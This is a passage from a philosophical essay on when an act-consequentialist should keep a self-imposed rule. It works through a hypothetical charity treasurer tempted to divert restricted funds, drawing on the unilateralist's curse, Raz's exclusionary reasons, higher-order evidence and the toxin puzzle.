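Consulting others is also useful when nobody is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can do something that affects everybody. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Most didn't, but the landowner Thomas Austin thought that a few "could do little harm" and brought them in, and the rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. In such groups, the person with the most favourable opinion of an act determines whether it happens, and that person is likely to be the most mistaken.

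In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an act. The true value is V, and every estimate is V plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Each person acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, then the probability that at least one person does a harmful act is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that an act is harmful by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates of its value, and that these errors follow a bell curve. One person acting alone will do it about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody does it rises to about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or leans towards acting.

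If the treasurer shares access to the charity's bank account with three colleagues, and all four have considered the diversion, she may be the one who acts simply because she overestimates its value the most. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that she estimate its value on the assumption that the other three have made lower estimates and decided against it. She should do this even before she knows what they think, because her decision makes a difference only if they have all decided against it. If the others have never thought of the diversion, their inaction isn't evidence against it, and the unilateralist's curse gives her no extra reason for caution.

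The model also gives a threshold for overriding the refusal. Suppose the true values of possible acts are spread around zero with the same standard deviation as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, at least one standard deviation. The threshold rises with the number of people but stays finite, so the curse supports a presumption against acting alone rather than a ban.

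Few people could work out such a threshold in practice, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler remedies. The group could share its information, follow existing laws and customs, or vote. In the example above, at least one of five people acting independently would do the harmful act 58% of the time, whereas a majority of the five would approve it only about 3% of the time. Members who lose the vote can still disagree, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

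Conformity has a poor record in some famous cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses this concession in its reply. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have made such acts too rare anyway. They also suggest letting more people into the imagined vote, since many outsiders would have supported Ellsberg. The treasurer would then count the donors and the people each programme serves, as well as her colleagues.

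Another forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that fully rational agents can correct for it without talking to each other. But such agents would need to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable those others are, and the treasurer may know neither.

### How firm the rule should be

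A rule can be more or less difficult to override, and each strength protects against a different kind of error.

| Strength | What would override it | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | A careful estimate that an exception is better | Slips, haste and the effort of calculating | Most of the damage from bias, which affects careful estimates too |
| Strong presumption | Evidence far stronger than the agent would usually need | Weak evidence and a bias whose size she roughly knows | Many justified exceptions, and some bad ones if the bias is larger than she thinks |
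| Exclusion of certain reasons | Reasons of a kind that she has not excluded | Misjudging the excluded reasons, however weighty they seem | Every exception that only the excluded reasons would justify |
| Absolute ban | Nothing | All of these, and self-deception about whether an exception applies | Every justified exception, including one that would prevent a catastrophe |

A rule of thumb, such as getting three quotes before buying office equipment, suits frequent decisions that matter little. It would hardly restrain the treasurer, who has already made a careful estimate and believes it.

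With her original error rates and the same bell curves as before, her best policy is a strong presumption against diverting. She would divert only on evidence at least 76 times as likely to turn up in a justified case as in an unjustified one. In 1,000 cases, she would make about eight of the 50 justified diversions and about one of the 950 unjustified ones, gaining 82 lives and losing 37, a net gain of 45 lives over refusing every time.

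If she also has the earlier bias of half a standard deviation and doesn't know it, the same threshold would lead her to make about 16 justified diversions and between four and five unjustified ones. She would gain 158 lives and lose 176, which is 18 worse than refusing every time. A fairly small hidden bias therefore turns the benefit of even her very demanding presumption into a loss. If she knew the size of the bias, she could raise the threshold to match, though whether she would then still need the rule is a separate question. If she doesn't know it, she needs a rule that doesn't depend on how strong the evidence looks to her.

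The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described such a rule in his work on authority, which Rocchè sets out in detail. Raz distinguishes first-order reasons, which count for or against an act, from second-order reasons, which are reasons to act or not to act for some other reason. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act for certain first-order reasons. When two first-order reasons conflict, the stronger one prevails, but an exclusionary reason prevails over any conflicting reason within its scope, however strong.

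In Rocchè's example, an officer orders a soldier to take a civilian's van. If the order were just one more reason in favour, the soldier would weigh it against the others and might still decide that taking the van was pointless. On Raz's account, the order is a reason to take the van and also a reason not to act on considerations that it was the officer's job to settle, such as whether the van will be any use. If the van is useless, that is still a reason not to take it, but the soldier should not act on that reason. A cancelled reason is different, because when a friend releases someone from a promise, the promise no longer gives any reason to do what it required.

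For the treasurer, the excluded reason would be the good that the money could do elsewhere. The ten lives still matter, and she may wish she could save them, but she doesn't move the fund for their sake, and she wouldn't even if she believed it would save 10,000. She can still act on reasons outside the excluded class, for instance if the donors consent or a court orders her to release the money. If the donors' programme turns out to be dangerous, she can stop paying for it without sending the money anywhere else.

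Raz's main argument for treating orders this way is that people may more often do what they have most reason to do if they follow an authority than if they judge for themselves. He accepts that they will sometimes follow mistaken orders, because if they could challenge every mistaken order, they would lose the advantage of accepting a more reliable guide. Raz was writing about authorities such as governments, which often know more than the people they direct or can coordinate them. A rule that the treasurer made for herself has neither advantage. But she may have made it when she was calmer, and the law and other charities' experience also support the rule on restricted funds.

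Excluding reasons also takes effort. Rocchè argues that rule-followers must suppress their own sense of justice while knowing that the rule is sometimes wrong, so a simpler way of deciding may feel harder. He doesn't test this hypothesis. If he is right, the treasurer may find it hardest to keep excluding reasons when she is surest about the ten lives, which is also when she most needs to.

She can try to get around the exclusion by calling the diversion a temporary loan, or by persuading herself that the donors would have consented. An absolute ban rules out these excuses too, but it also binds her when the fund is the only money available to stop an epidemic. She could defend such a ban only if her claims became less reliable at least as fast as they became larger, and nobody has shown that they do. For this reason, Yudkowsky's doubt about absolute injunctions seems right. Some rule-consequentialists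 handle emergencies like the epidemic with a separate rule about preventing disaster.

The treasurer's best choice appears to be an exclusion with a short written list of exceptions, with someone else deciding when they apply. Lying to auditors deserves the same treatment. A presumption is enough for lying in general, because justified exceptions are common. A strong presumption also fits Haukelid's silence, since someone in his position had to be able to consider how great the danger was.

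### Refusal also has victims

A refusal at any of these strengths will sometimes leave people to die whom an exception would have saved. The reliability condition covers these deaths, but if the treasurer distrusts her judgement, she also has no obvious right to trust it when it favours leaving the money alone. Refusing is comfortable, because people rarely blame a treasurer for not saving lives with somebody else's donation. Self-distrust therefore cannot justify a general policy of doing nothing when in doubt.

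Bostrom and colleagues describe a version of their curse in which everybody must cooperate to achieve a good outcome, so any one person can prevent it. For example, a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Suppose an emergency payment needs four people's signatures, and its true benefit equals one standard deviation of the errors in their estimates. About half the time, at least one of them will wrongly think the payment harmful and block it. If the treasurer is one of the four, she should be readier to sign than her own estimate suggests, because her refusal changes the outcome only when the other three are willing to sign.

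The five questions apply to omissions too. Suppose the treasurer hears that the donors' programme is using an unsafe medicine. She may be tempted to wait, since the report would embarrass the charity and is perhaps untrue. Good reasons for keeping quiet are rare, the harm is irreversible, and she may never find out how many patients she could have protected. She can also define the omission clearly as failing to tell the trustees on the day she hears of it. These answers make a good case for a fixed refusal to keep silent. The refusal will produce some false alarms that take up a few hours of other people's time, but a delay could lead to 30 deaths.

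She can reduce the harm done by the rule on restricted funds in the same way, by keeping it narrow. The rule forbids her to move the money in secret, but it lets her tell the donors that she thinks the money would save more lives elsewhere and ask them to lift the restriction. If they agree in time in three out of every ten cases where moving the money would be justified, the rule loses an average of seven lives per case instead of ten.

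## Whether including one's own error in the calculation makes the rule unnecessary

Even a narrow refusal will sometimes stop the treasurer from saving people, so she has reason to ask whether she could get the same protection without it. According to the recalculation objection, an agent who knows her error rate should include it in her calculation, and then she needs no rule. The treasurer would refuse because of the mistakes she is likely to make, and she can weigh their probabilities and consequences as she would anything else. If her verdicts in favour of diverting are usually wrong, she can lower her confidence until it matches her record. If a rare scandal could lead to thousands of deaths, she can add that risk to the expected harm of diverting.

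The objection is hard to answer because its premises include everything she believes about her own weaknesses. More evidence of bias won't help her, since she would include it in the calculation too. The objection also strengthens the charge of incoherence. If the rule conflicts with her corrected calculation, she can follow the rule only by choosing the act with the lower expected value, even though she has already allowed for every failing the rule was meant to guard against.

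In his essay on ethical injunctions on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky raises an objection to his own view: someone who knows about biased judgement and hidden disasters could "simply redo the calculation", and rob banks if the benefits still outweighed the harms. Whether that would be sensible depends on what the corrected calculation shows and how far anyone can trust the correction.

### When the corrected figure favours refusing

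The treasurer began with 90% confidence that her diversion was justified. Suppose she replaces that figure with 19%, the share of her verdicts in favour of diverting that her original error rates would make correct:

0.19 × 10 − 0.81 × 40 = 1.9 − 32.4 = −30.5

Refusing now maximises expected value, so any act-consequentialist who goes by expected value would also refuse. Her refusal conflicted with her aim because the calculation with 90% left out her record. Once she includes the record, the conflict disappears, and so does any obvious need for a rule. A rule might save her from looking up the 19% each time, but she could ignore it whenever she had time to do the calculation.

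She does have to use the right figure when she corrects for her own error. With the same error rates, she decides 805 of 1,000 cases correctly, making 45 justified diversions and refusing 760 unjustified ones. If she used this 80.5% as her confidence, the expected value of diverting the fund would be 8.05 − 7.8, a gain of a quarter of a life, and she would divert it. But most of her successes are refusals, which show very little about how often she is right when she decides to divert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* cites Yoaav Isaacs for the general point that an estimate of one's own reliability must account for base rates.

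### What evidence of one's own errors should do to a belief

The treasurer's record is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, not about the question itself. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives the example of a hospital doctor who diagnoses a patient, prescribes drugs, and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has no connection with the patient's illness, but it gives him a reason to be less confident in his diagnosis until he has checked it.

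A rested colleague who reads the same chart has no reason to doubt her own diagnosis, even if she knows about the 36 hours. Christensen notes that the relevance of such evidence often depends on who is doing the thinking. Similarly, the treasurer's poor record is a reason for her to doubt the diversion, but a colleague with a better record could justifiably be more confident after studying the same papers. This is a reason to let the colleague decide, and the treasurer doesn't benefit from the colleague's better judgement if she only corrects her own figures in private.

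Higher-order evidence also seems to require people to set aside reasons they still have. If the treasurer could use her figures to dismiss her record, she could argue that she is usually wrong about diversions, but this one would save lives, so this time she must be right. No record, however bad, could then lower her confidence. Many epistemologists therefore hold that someone in her position must estimate her reliability independently of the reasoning in doubt.

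Roger White has discussed, without quite defending, a rule for how far her confidence should fall. Under this rule, her confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability she could have expected beforehand. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, test the rule on Anton, an anaesthetist who correctly works out that a patient needs dose B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms are in fact harmless, but Anton has no way of knowing that. White's rule gives him 60% confidence in dose B. But suppose his colleague Anna has chosen dose A, hears the same story and ends up 60% confident in A. The rule counts her as just as rational as Anton, even though she misread the evidence they shared.

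Sliwa and Horowitz therefore assign the 60% to whichever dose the evidence really favours, so that Anton is fully rational and Anna is not. This seems right as a standard, but it doesn't help Anton or Anna decide, because each thinks the evidence favours the dose they chose. It does show that a treasurer who has misread her figures can't correct the mistake merely by becoming less confident in her conclusion.

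### Whether good reasoning can stand

Some philosophers deny that evidence of error must always lower a person's confidence. *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (Lasonen-Aarnio, 2013) describes a climber who has carefully checked the anchor and rope and is about to abseil. The climber then learns that the altitude may have caused mild hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving it feeling normal. Most epistemologists would say that the climber should now be less sure of the anchor.

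Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no satisfactory set of rules for belief could require this in every case. Suppose one rule tells the climber to accept the conclusions of sound reasoning, and another tells her to give up a belief when she has evidence that she reasoned badly. She needs a third rule to settle which to follow when they conflict. But she could also get evidence that she has misapplied the third rule, and then she would need a fourth. Either this never ends, or it stops at some rule that she should follow whatever evidence there is against it. If any rule can be exempt in this way, it is hard to see why the rule about sound reasoning shouldn't be. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that some theories of higher-order evidence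 escape this argument, though they face other problems that Lasonen-Aarnio raises.

If Lasonen-Aarnio's conclusion is correct, a treasurer whose papers really do support 85% confidence may be 85% confident, whatever her record. Sliwa and Horowitz object to views of this kind by extending Anton's case to a series of patients. He still believes the chef as he works out a dose for each one. If he may be confident of each dose, he can conclude, without checking anything, that he got every one right and that the mushrooms never affected him. A treasurer who had secretly diverted five funds could decide in the same way that she had a perfect record, because she had judged each diversion justified.

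The two sides disagree more about what to believe than about what to do. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that people who ignore evidence of their own errors deserve criticism, because this is a bad habit for anyone who wants true beliefs. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, thinks that the sleepless doctor may keep believing a correct diagnosis but shouldn't prescribe the drug until someone has checked. A doctor's duty of care may require him not only to know that the dose is right, but also to know that he knows it.

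Weatherson adds a case in which the evidence of error points the other way. Helen has been on duty for twelve hours, and she knows that doctors at this stage of a shift are usually too cautious. She thinks a drug would probably help her patient but might harm him. Further tests would settle the matter, but he would remain in discomfort during them. If she corrected for this excess caution, she would skip the tests. Weatherson calls this "a horrible breach of good medical practice" and recommends the cautious act whenever the medical evidence and the evidence about the doctor conflict.

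A consequentialist cannot simply adopt that principle. Weatherson supports it with the doctor's duty to do no harm, which treats harm done by acting as worse than harm done by waiting, but a consequentialist also has to count the patient's discomfort during the wait. She could still agree about Helen, because the drug might do far more damage than a few more hours of discomfort. If the tests took weeks, and researchers had measured how overcautious tired doctors are, she might have to disagree. So the treasurer can't settle her own case by asking which act is the cautious one. She needs the figures, and a supporter of recalculation will say that if she needs them, she should calculate with them.

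### When the correction may be wrong too

The figures may not always come out at 19%. Suppose the treasurer starts from there and then allows for facts that seem to set her case apart. There is an unusually good study of the other programme, the charity has a reserve that could protect the donors' work, and a colleague agrees with her. After all this she arrives at 85%, which is above the 80% she needs:

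0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 8.5 − 6 = 2.5

Recalculating now favours the diversion, and the rule forbids it. But each of these adjustments was a judgement of her own, and she made it while hoping that the answer would come out above 80%. Imagine that only 30% of the verdicts that treasurers reach in this way are right, even though they have all tried to correct for their records. The expected value is then

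0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 40 = 3 − 28 = −25

If she acted on twenty such verdicts, six diversions would gain 60 lives and fourteen would lose 560, a net loss of 500. If the 85% had been accurate, the same twenty diversions would have gained 50 lives overall.

A supporter of recalculation would have the treasurer put 30% into the calculation and refuse. She could do that if someone gave her the figure on a calm day. It is harder when she is tempted, because the 30% is an average for a group and she already believes that her case is unusual. She can say that the others had worse studies and no reserve. She got from 19% to 85% by reasoning this way, and she could get from 30% back to 85% just as easily. Such a claim is sometimes true, because some people do have better evidence than the average member of their group. But she would have to decide whether it was true using the same judgement that the 30%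 gives her reason to doubt.

It also matters which verdicts the 30% describes. If it comes from treasurers who had never seen the figure, she can learn from their mistakes. If it describes verdicts that people reach after considering everything, including the 30% itself, her position is much stranger. Egan and Elga's *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005) distinguishes unreliable judgement, which doesn't track the truth well, from anti-reliable judgement, which tends to be wrong. It also proves limits on how mistaken anyone can reasonably think she is about a subject. Weatherson quotes its example of "AE", who tends to take the wrong road at junctions. He can't fix this by going against his first instinct, because he is still usually wrong after second-guessing himself. As soon as he is confident that he should turn left, he has evidence that he should turn right. Egan and Elga conclude that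 he should have no strong opinion about the road and should let somebody else navigate whenever possible.

The treasurer is not as badly off as AE. If only 5% of tempting diversions are justified, verdicts that are right 30% of the time are much better than guesses, though not nearly reliable enough for what is at stake. But she can't coherently believe both that this diversion is 85% likely to be justified and that such beliefs, formed on everything she knows, are right only 30% of the time. If she accepts the 30%, she has to give up the 85%, and with it her reason to divert. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) goes further, arguing that real people can sometimes be more rational for regarding themselves as anti-experts.

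Weatherson resists the conclusion about AE. If nine experts say p is true, and an anti-expert who has consulted them agrees, he may keep believing p. His own agreement is slight evidence against p, but the nine opinions are still good evidence for it. This gives the treasurer a reason to look for opinions that don't depend on her own judgement. Her colleague's agreement may not be independent if he has read only her summary.

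Yudkowsky answers the recalculation objection by asking, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He wants his unfinished AI to shut down without reconsidering because the same faulty system would do the reconsidering. He is also impatient with people who learn one or two reasons behind an ethical rule and decide that they can drop the rule and allow for those reasons consciously. He thinks people who really understood the reasons would mostly keep the rule and know why. But he accepts that the answer to "Am I still dumber than my ethics?" isn't automatically yes.

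Miriam Schoenfield's distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this reply more precise. Someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 but is always late would do best to follow perfectly a plan to leave at 10:30, but the best plan for her to make is to leave at 10. For the treasurer, "correct for every error and then do what is best" is an excellent plan to follow, because someone who followed it perfectly would find the justified exceptions. But if her verdicts are right 30% of the time when she tries to follow it, she loses an average of 25 lives whenever she acts on it, and "never divert a restricted fund" is the better plan to make.

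The best answer to the recalculation objection seems to be that the treasurer can only choose between following a rule and trying to do a calculation that correctly includes every error. The objector is right that no rule can do better than that calculation done correctly, but the treasurer may fail to do it correctly. Sophie Horowitz has complained that, as an account of rational belief, this distinction between trying and succeeding lets in plans such as having a sandwich before thinking. That may be awkward for a theory of belief, but a consequentialist can accept such plans, since she should eat first if it helps her reason better.

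### Where the correcting stops

If reasoning about one's own reasoning can go wrong, so can the reasoning that led the treasurer to adopt a rule. If she pressed Yudkowsky's question far enough, she would have no more reason to trust her refusal than her calculation.

Weatherson uses a similar regress against the idea that, once a person has judged some evidence, the fact that she made the judgement takes the evidence's place. She could then judge that fact, and her new judgement would take its place in turn. She could repeat this until she had no evidence left. He also describes someone who follows baseball and knows that he is slightly overconfident. When his confidence in a result is x, the confidence he should have is

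y = x + sin(2πx)/50

This lowers figures between 50% and 100% and raises those between 0% and 50%. If he starts at 85%, he should move to 83.4%. But if he keeps putting the result back into the formula, he gets 81.7%, then 79.8%, and eventually a figure close to 50%. With the treasurer's stakes, the third round would change the verdict on the diversion from good to bad, although she had learned nothing since the first.

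The mistake is to apply a correction meant for raw judgements to figures that already include it. To correct those figures again, she needs separate evidence about how they turn out, such as the 30%. If she has no record of how well people make the next correction, she has no basis for correcting further and should stop. The regress therefore ends when she has no more evidence, and she doesn't need a final level of reasoning that is free from error.

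Some philosophers do want a final level. Adam Elga argues that a fundamental rule for forming beliefs must be dogmatic about its own correctness. He compares it to a consumer magazine that also rates consumer magazines. It has to rank itself first, because otherwise it would be recommending another magazine's advice about toasters over its own. Bradley replies in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* (2019) that an editor who knows a rival has a bigger budget and more evidence should recommend the rival. He argues that people can rationally doubt any rule for forming beliefs.

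The treasurer can likewise doubt her refusal and still keep it, provided it has better support than the calculation it overrules. It may have that support if she adopted it before she had a favourite programme. On her original figures, she would lose far fewer lives by always refusing than by acting on her own verdicts. She would have much less reason to trust a rule she had made because she was dreading an audit. Reasoning about general policy is safer when people do it with better evidence and less at stake for themselves, not simply because it is more abstract.

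### When the best correction still favours diverting

The treasurer may have much better grounds for the 85%. Suppose two outside reviewers who had never heard of her favourite programme have checked and approved her diversion. Over their long record, 85% of the diversions they approved turned out to be justified, and nobody has a better estimate. The expected gain is again 2.5 lives, and her rule still forbids the diversion.

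Smart's charge of rule worship is hardest to answer here, because the calculation already includes the 15% chance that she is wrong and everything she knows about her own bias. She might reply that he was criticizing someone who knows that breaking the rule will do better and has perfect faith in her own impartiality, and that she has neither. But if she refuses because she might be mistaken, she counts the same doubt twice. On average, she would save 2.5 fewer lives by keeping a rule she adopted to save lives.

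In *The Rule of Rules* (2001), the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin call this difficulty "the gap", because good reasons to adopt a rule may not be good reasons to follow it in a particular case. For example, a legislature may do best to set a speed limit without exceptions, since drivers who decide for themselves make too many mistakes. But a man driving an injured child to hospital along an empty road may be right that he should go faster. The legislature's reasons are good, but they don't give him a reason to slow down. A fine might, although he would then be slowing down to avoid the fine. Someone who makes a rule for herself must both choose the rule and decide whether to follow it in each case, so she faces the same difficulty.

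Sometimes the gap shows only that the rule was too broad. If the treasurer knew when she adopted her refusal that these reviewers would be right 85% of the time, she could have allowed the diversions they approved. She would have gained an average of 2.5 lives from each and kept her protection against the rest. Better wording can close the gap unless something good depends on her rule having no exceptions.

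### Rewards for being resolved

Gregory Kavka described the purest case of this in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable device detects the intention, the money will be in her account by morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and the billionaire forbids her to arrange a bet or hypnosis that would give her a reason to drink. By the afternoon she will already have the million or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she knows this tonight, it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention merely because having it would benefit them, if they see no reason to carry it out.

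A donor could put the treasurer in the same position. He offers her a fund that will save 100 lives if she leaves it alone. He will give it to her only if she is firmly resolved never to divert it, and he is an excellent judge of character. She expects that, once she has the money, the reviewers will approve a diversion with an expected gain of 2.5 lives. Her calculation already includes the small chance that he will find out. If she makes the resolution and keeps it, she will save 100 lives. If she makes it and then drops it, she will save 102.5 on average. If she can't sincerely make it, she won't get the fund and will save nobody.

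David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), proposes a test that would have the treasurer refuse. He argues that it is rational to carry out a plan if the agent can still expect to do better by carrying it out than she would have done had she never adopted it. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so it is rational to drink the toxin. The treasurer saves 100 lives by keeping her resolution and would have saved none without it, so it is rational for her to refuse the diversion. The test doesn't support carrying out a failed threat, because doing so would leave the person who made it worse off than if she had never made it.

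Gauthier's test gives odd results for a rule that nobody else knows about. If the treasurer's first temptation is a diversion that the reviewers have approved, the rule has done no good so far and she would have done better without it, so the test permits her to divert. If she has already refused five times, saving about seven lives each time on average, she has done much better overall with the rule than she would have without it, and the test counts against diverting. Yet the diversion has the same expected gain in both situations.

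In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen compares agents by how they deal with their own future choices. A "sophisticated" agent predicts her later preferences and adopts only plans that she expects to want to carry out when the time comes. She would have to turn the donor down. A "resolute" agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so she gets the fund and saves 100 people. McClennen argues that being resolute is rational because the resolute agent does better by her own standards.

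The main objection to both Gauthier and McClennen is that the treasurer already has the fund when she has to choose. Refusing now does nothing to secure it, and 102.5 lives are better than 100. Their arguments give her an excellent reason to become resolute, and even to take a pill that would make her so, but they don't show that the resolute act has the best consequences when she has to choose. An act-consequentialist can therefore praise her for being the kind of person who refuses and still say that the refusal is wrong. Parfit called such acts "blameless wrongdoing".

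Michael Bratman, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), distinguishes toxin cases from ordinary temptation by how the agent will feel afterwards. Someone who meant to stop after one glass of wine but drank more will probably regret it the next morning, while someone who won the million without drinking the toxin will regret nothing. Bratman thinks that expected regret can make it rational to keep a resolution about wine, but that it doesn't support drinking the toxin. The treasurer should expect to regret acting on one of her verdicts if they are right only 30% of the time. If they are right 85% of the time, she probably won't regret it, although she may regret it bitterly when the verdict is wrong.

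Richard Holton's defence of resolutions in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) fits cases of temptation even better. He notices that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so that after two glasses of wine a third seems reasonable. He argues that it can be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering a resolution in response to the temptation it was meant to resist, even if anyone who did reconsider would rationally change her mind. On this view, the treasurer can refuse without reopening the question, so she doesn't have to believe that refusing has the higher expected value.

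Holton's account is much less useful to someone who has already reconsidered, properly and with good advice, because it defends not reconsidering and gives no reason to reject the conclusion she reached. It also requires the treasurer to tell temptation apart from new information. If she learns that the donors' programme is using an unsafe medicine, she should certainly reconsider. A new study of her favourite programme is a less clear case, since people who want to reconsider can usually find some new information.

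### How far each defence goes

| The treasurer's situation | Expected value of diverting | What can justify refusing | What remains of the recalculation objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her corrected figure is 19%, and it is accurate | −30.5 | The calculation | The rule saves time but is otherwise unnecessary |
| Her corrected figure is 85%, but such verdicts are right 30% of the time | +2.5 by her own estimate, −25 in fact | Yudkowsky's reply, Schoenfield's best plan to make and Holton's habit of not reconsidering | Someone else could apply the 30% for her, so a good outside check might replace the rule |
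| Her figure is 85%, reliable reviewers support it, and nothing depends on her having an absolute rule | +2.5 | Nothing that rests on self-distrust | It succeeds, and the rule needs an exception |
| Her figure is 85%, reliable reviewers support it, and she received the fund because she was resolved never to divert it | +2.5 | Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments, for those who judge the plan as a whole | Being resolved had the best results, but refusing now does not |

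Without the reviewers, the treasurer cannot tell a sound 85% from an unsound one, because she feels equally sure of both. By refusing, she gives up an average of 2.5 lives if the figure is sound and saves an average of 25 if it is not. She therefore does better by refusing every time if more than one in eleven of these verdicts is unsound. This is also a recalculation that includes her own error, but she can do it before she is tempted. It favours adopting the rule unless she has good evidence that nearly all such verdicts are sound.

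## Separating what makes an act right from how to decide

Adopting a rule and following it are separate choices, and when the treasurer has to decide whether to follow hers, she may believe that diverting funds would save more lives. Many act-consequentialists would tell her to follow the rule anyway, because they think outcomes determine only which acts are right, while her rule is part of how she decides what to do.

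This defence would explain how a consequentialist can keep a rule without worshipping it. But to use the defence, she must accept that a good method will sometimes lead her to the wrong act, and she must be better at choosing methods than at choosing acts.

### Sidgwick and Bales

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, Smart called Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* the best sustained exposition of act-utilitarianism. Before Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin had also separated the standard from people's conscious aims. He remarked that no sound utilitarian had ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal" (quoted in Pettit 2024, *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*).

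Sidgwick was stricter with people who have already worked out what would be best. He wrote that a utilitarian must think it is always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what he believes will most promote happiness. On this view, the treasurer could follow her rule without calculating, but once she believed that diverting the fund would save more lives, she would have to divert it.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, thinks Sidgwick was confused here. If the treasurer's belief is false, refusing is the right act even though she believes it is wrong. On her original error rates, her belief would be false in 81% of the cases where she wanted to divert. Railton adds that even when such a belief is true, the best character a person could have may sometimes lead her to act against it.

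Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, the Polish translation of his 1971 paper, discusses three attacks on act-utilitarianism. One is the practical objection that someone who stops to compare the results of saving and not saving a drowning man has in effect chosen not to save him. Another is that calculation leads to an infinite regress. If an agent can do A or B, calculating which is better is a further act, C. She then has to consider whether to do A, B or C, which is yet another act, so she never gets as far as doing anything.

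Richard Brandt makes the remaining attack. He imagines a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to save fuel by keeping their rooms no warmer than 50°F. The Frenchman expects nearly everyone to comply, so he concludes that heating his room to 70°F won't affect the war and will make one person more comfortable. If everyone in England reasoned like this, England would lose the war.

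Bales replies that all three are objections to deciding by estimating and comparing the consequences of each possible act, and that the standard of rightness is logically independent of that method. Similarly, he says, a man in a burning building would die if he stopped to calculate whether he could survive a jump from the window, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless.

Bales does not know which method people should use instead. He mentions following rules every time, as Moore advised, and consulting a horoscope. But he thinks the standard of rightness at least lets people compare methods, since a rule works well if accepting it increases the number of right acts.

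But counting right acts can favour the wrong method. On the original figures, the treasurer acts rightly in 805 of 1,000 cases if she judges each one and in 950 if she always refuses. These numbers stay the same if a justified diversion saves 1,000 lives instead of 10, but judging each case then saves 37,400 more lives than always refusing. Railton says in a footnote that the frequency of right acts settles the matter only if every act of that kind has the same amount of good at stake. The treasurer should therefore compare methods by the lives they save.

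### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Subjective consequentialism, as Railton defines it, is the view that people should always try to work out which act would do the most good, and then do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person decides. His sophisticated consequentialist is committed to living the life that does the most good but has no special attachment to any method of deciding.

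Railton illustrates this with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to think less about the score and get absorbed in the game. He does, starts to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and wins more. He hasn't deceived himself, and he would have given up the new approach if his game had got worse. Railton says that a sophisticated consequentialist should likewise meet a counterfactual condition. She need not do everything for the sake of the best outcome, but she would live differently if she thought her way of life was incompatible with it.

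Several of Railton's examples show deliberation leading to failure. A tightrope walker must not reflect on the value of concentrating. A timid employee knows that if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise he deserves, he will lose his nerve. The employee's case is closest to the treasurer's, because he can predict which mistake his deliberation will produce. He does better to decide in advance to ask, and she may likewise do better to decide in advance to refuse.

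A habit of helping at once in emergencies has the same structure. Someone with it will sometimes do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. But nobody can train herself to respond quickly only when a quick response is best, and without the habit she would act rightly less often. Railton extends the argument to commitments to rules, because human reasoning is "liable to a host of biases and errors". He would allow such a commitment to be strong enough to override the wish to act for the best, so that a person sometimes knowingly does the worse act.

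Juan, one of Railton's characters, does this. He and his wife Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip to see her, although he knows the fare would do more good paying for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But to have stayed at home and sent the money, Juan would have had to be less devoted to Linda, and that might have made him so cynical and self-centred that he did less good over his whole life.

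The treasurer's refusal is easier to defend than Juan's trip in one way, because Juan knows that the other act would be better, whereas she only believes it and has reason to doubt her belief. Her refusal is harder to defend in another way, because it does good mainly by preventing mistakes. If someone found another way to prevent the same mistakes while allowing the justified diversions, she could adopt it and lose very little. Juan's devotion, however, does a lot of good directly, and he probably can't remove the part of it that leads to this particular trip.

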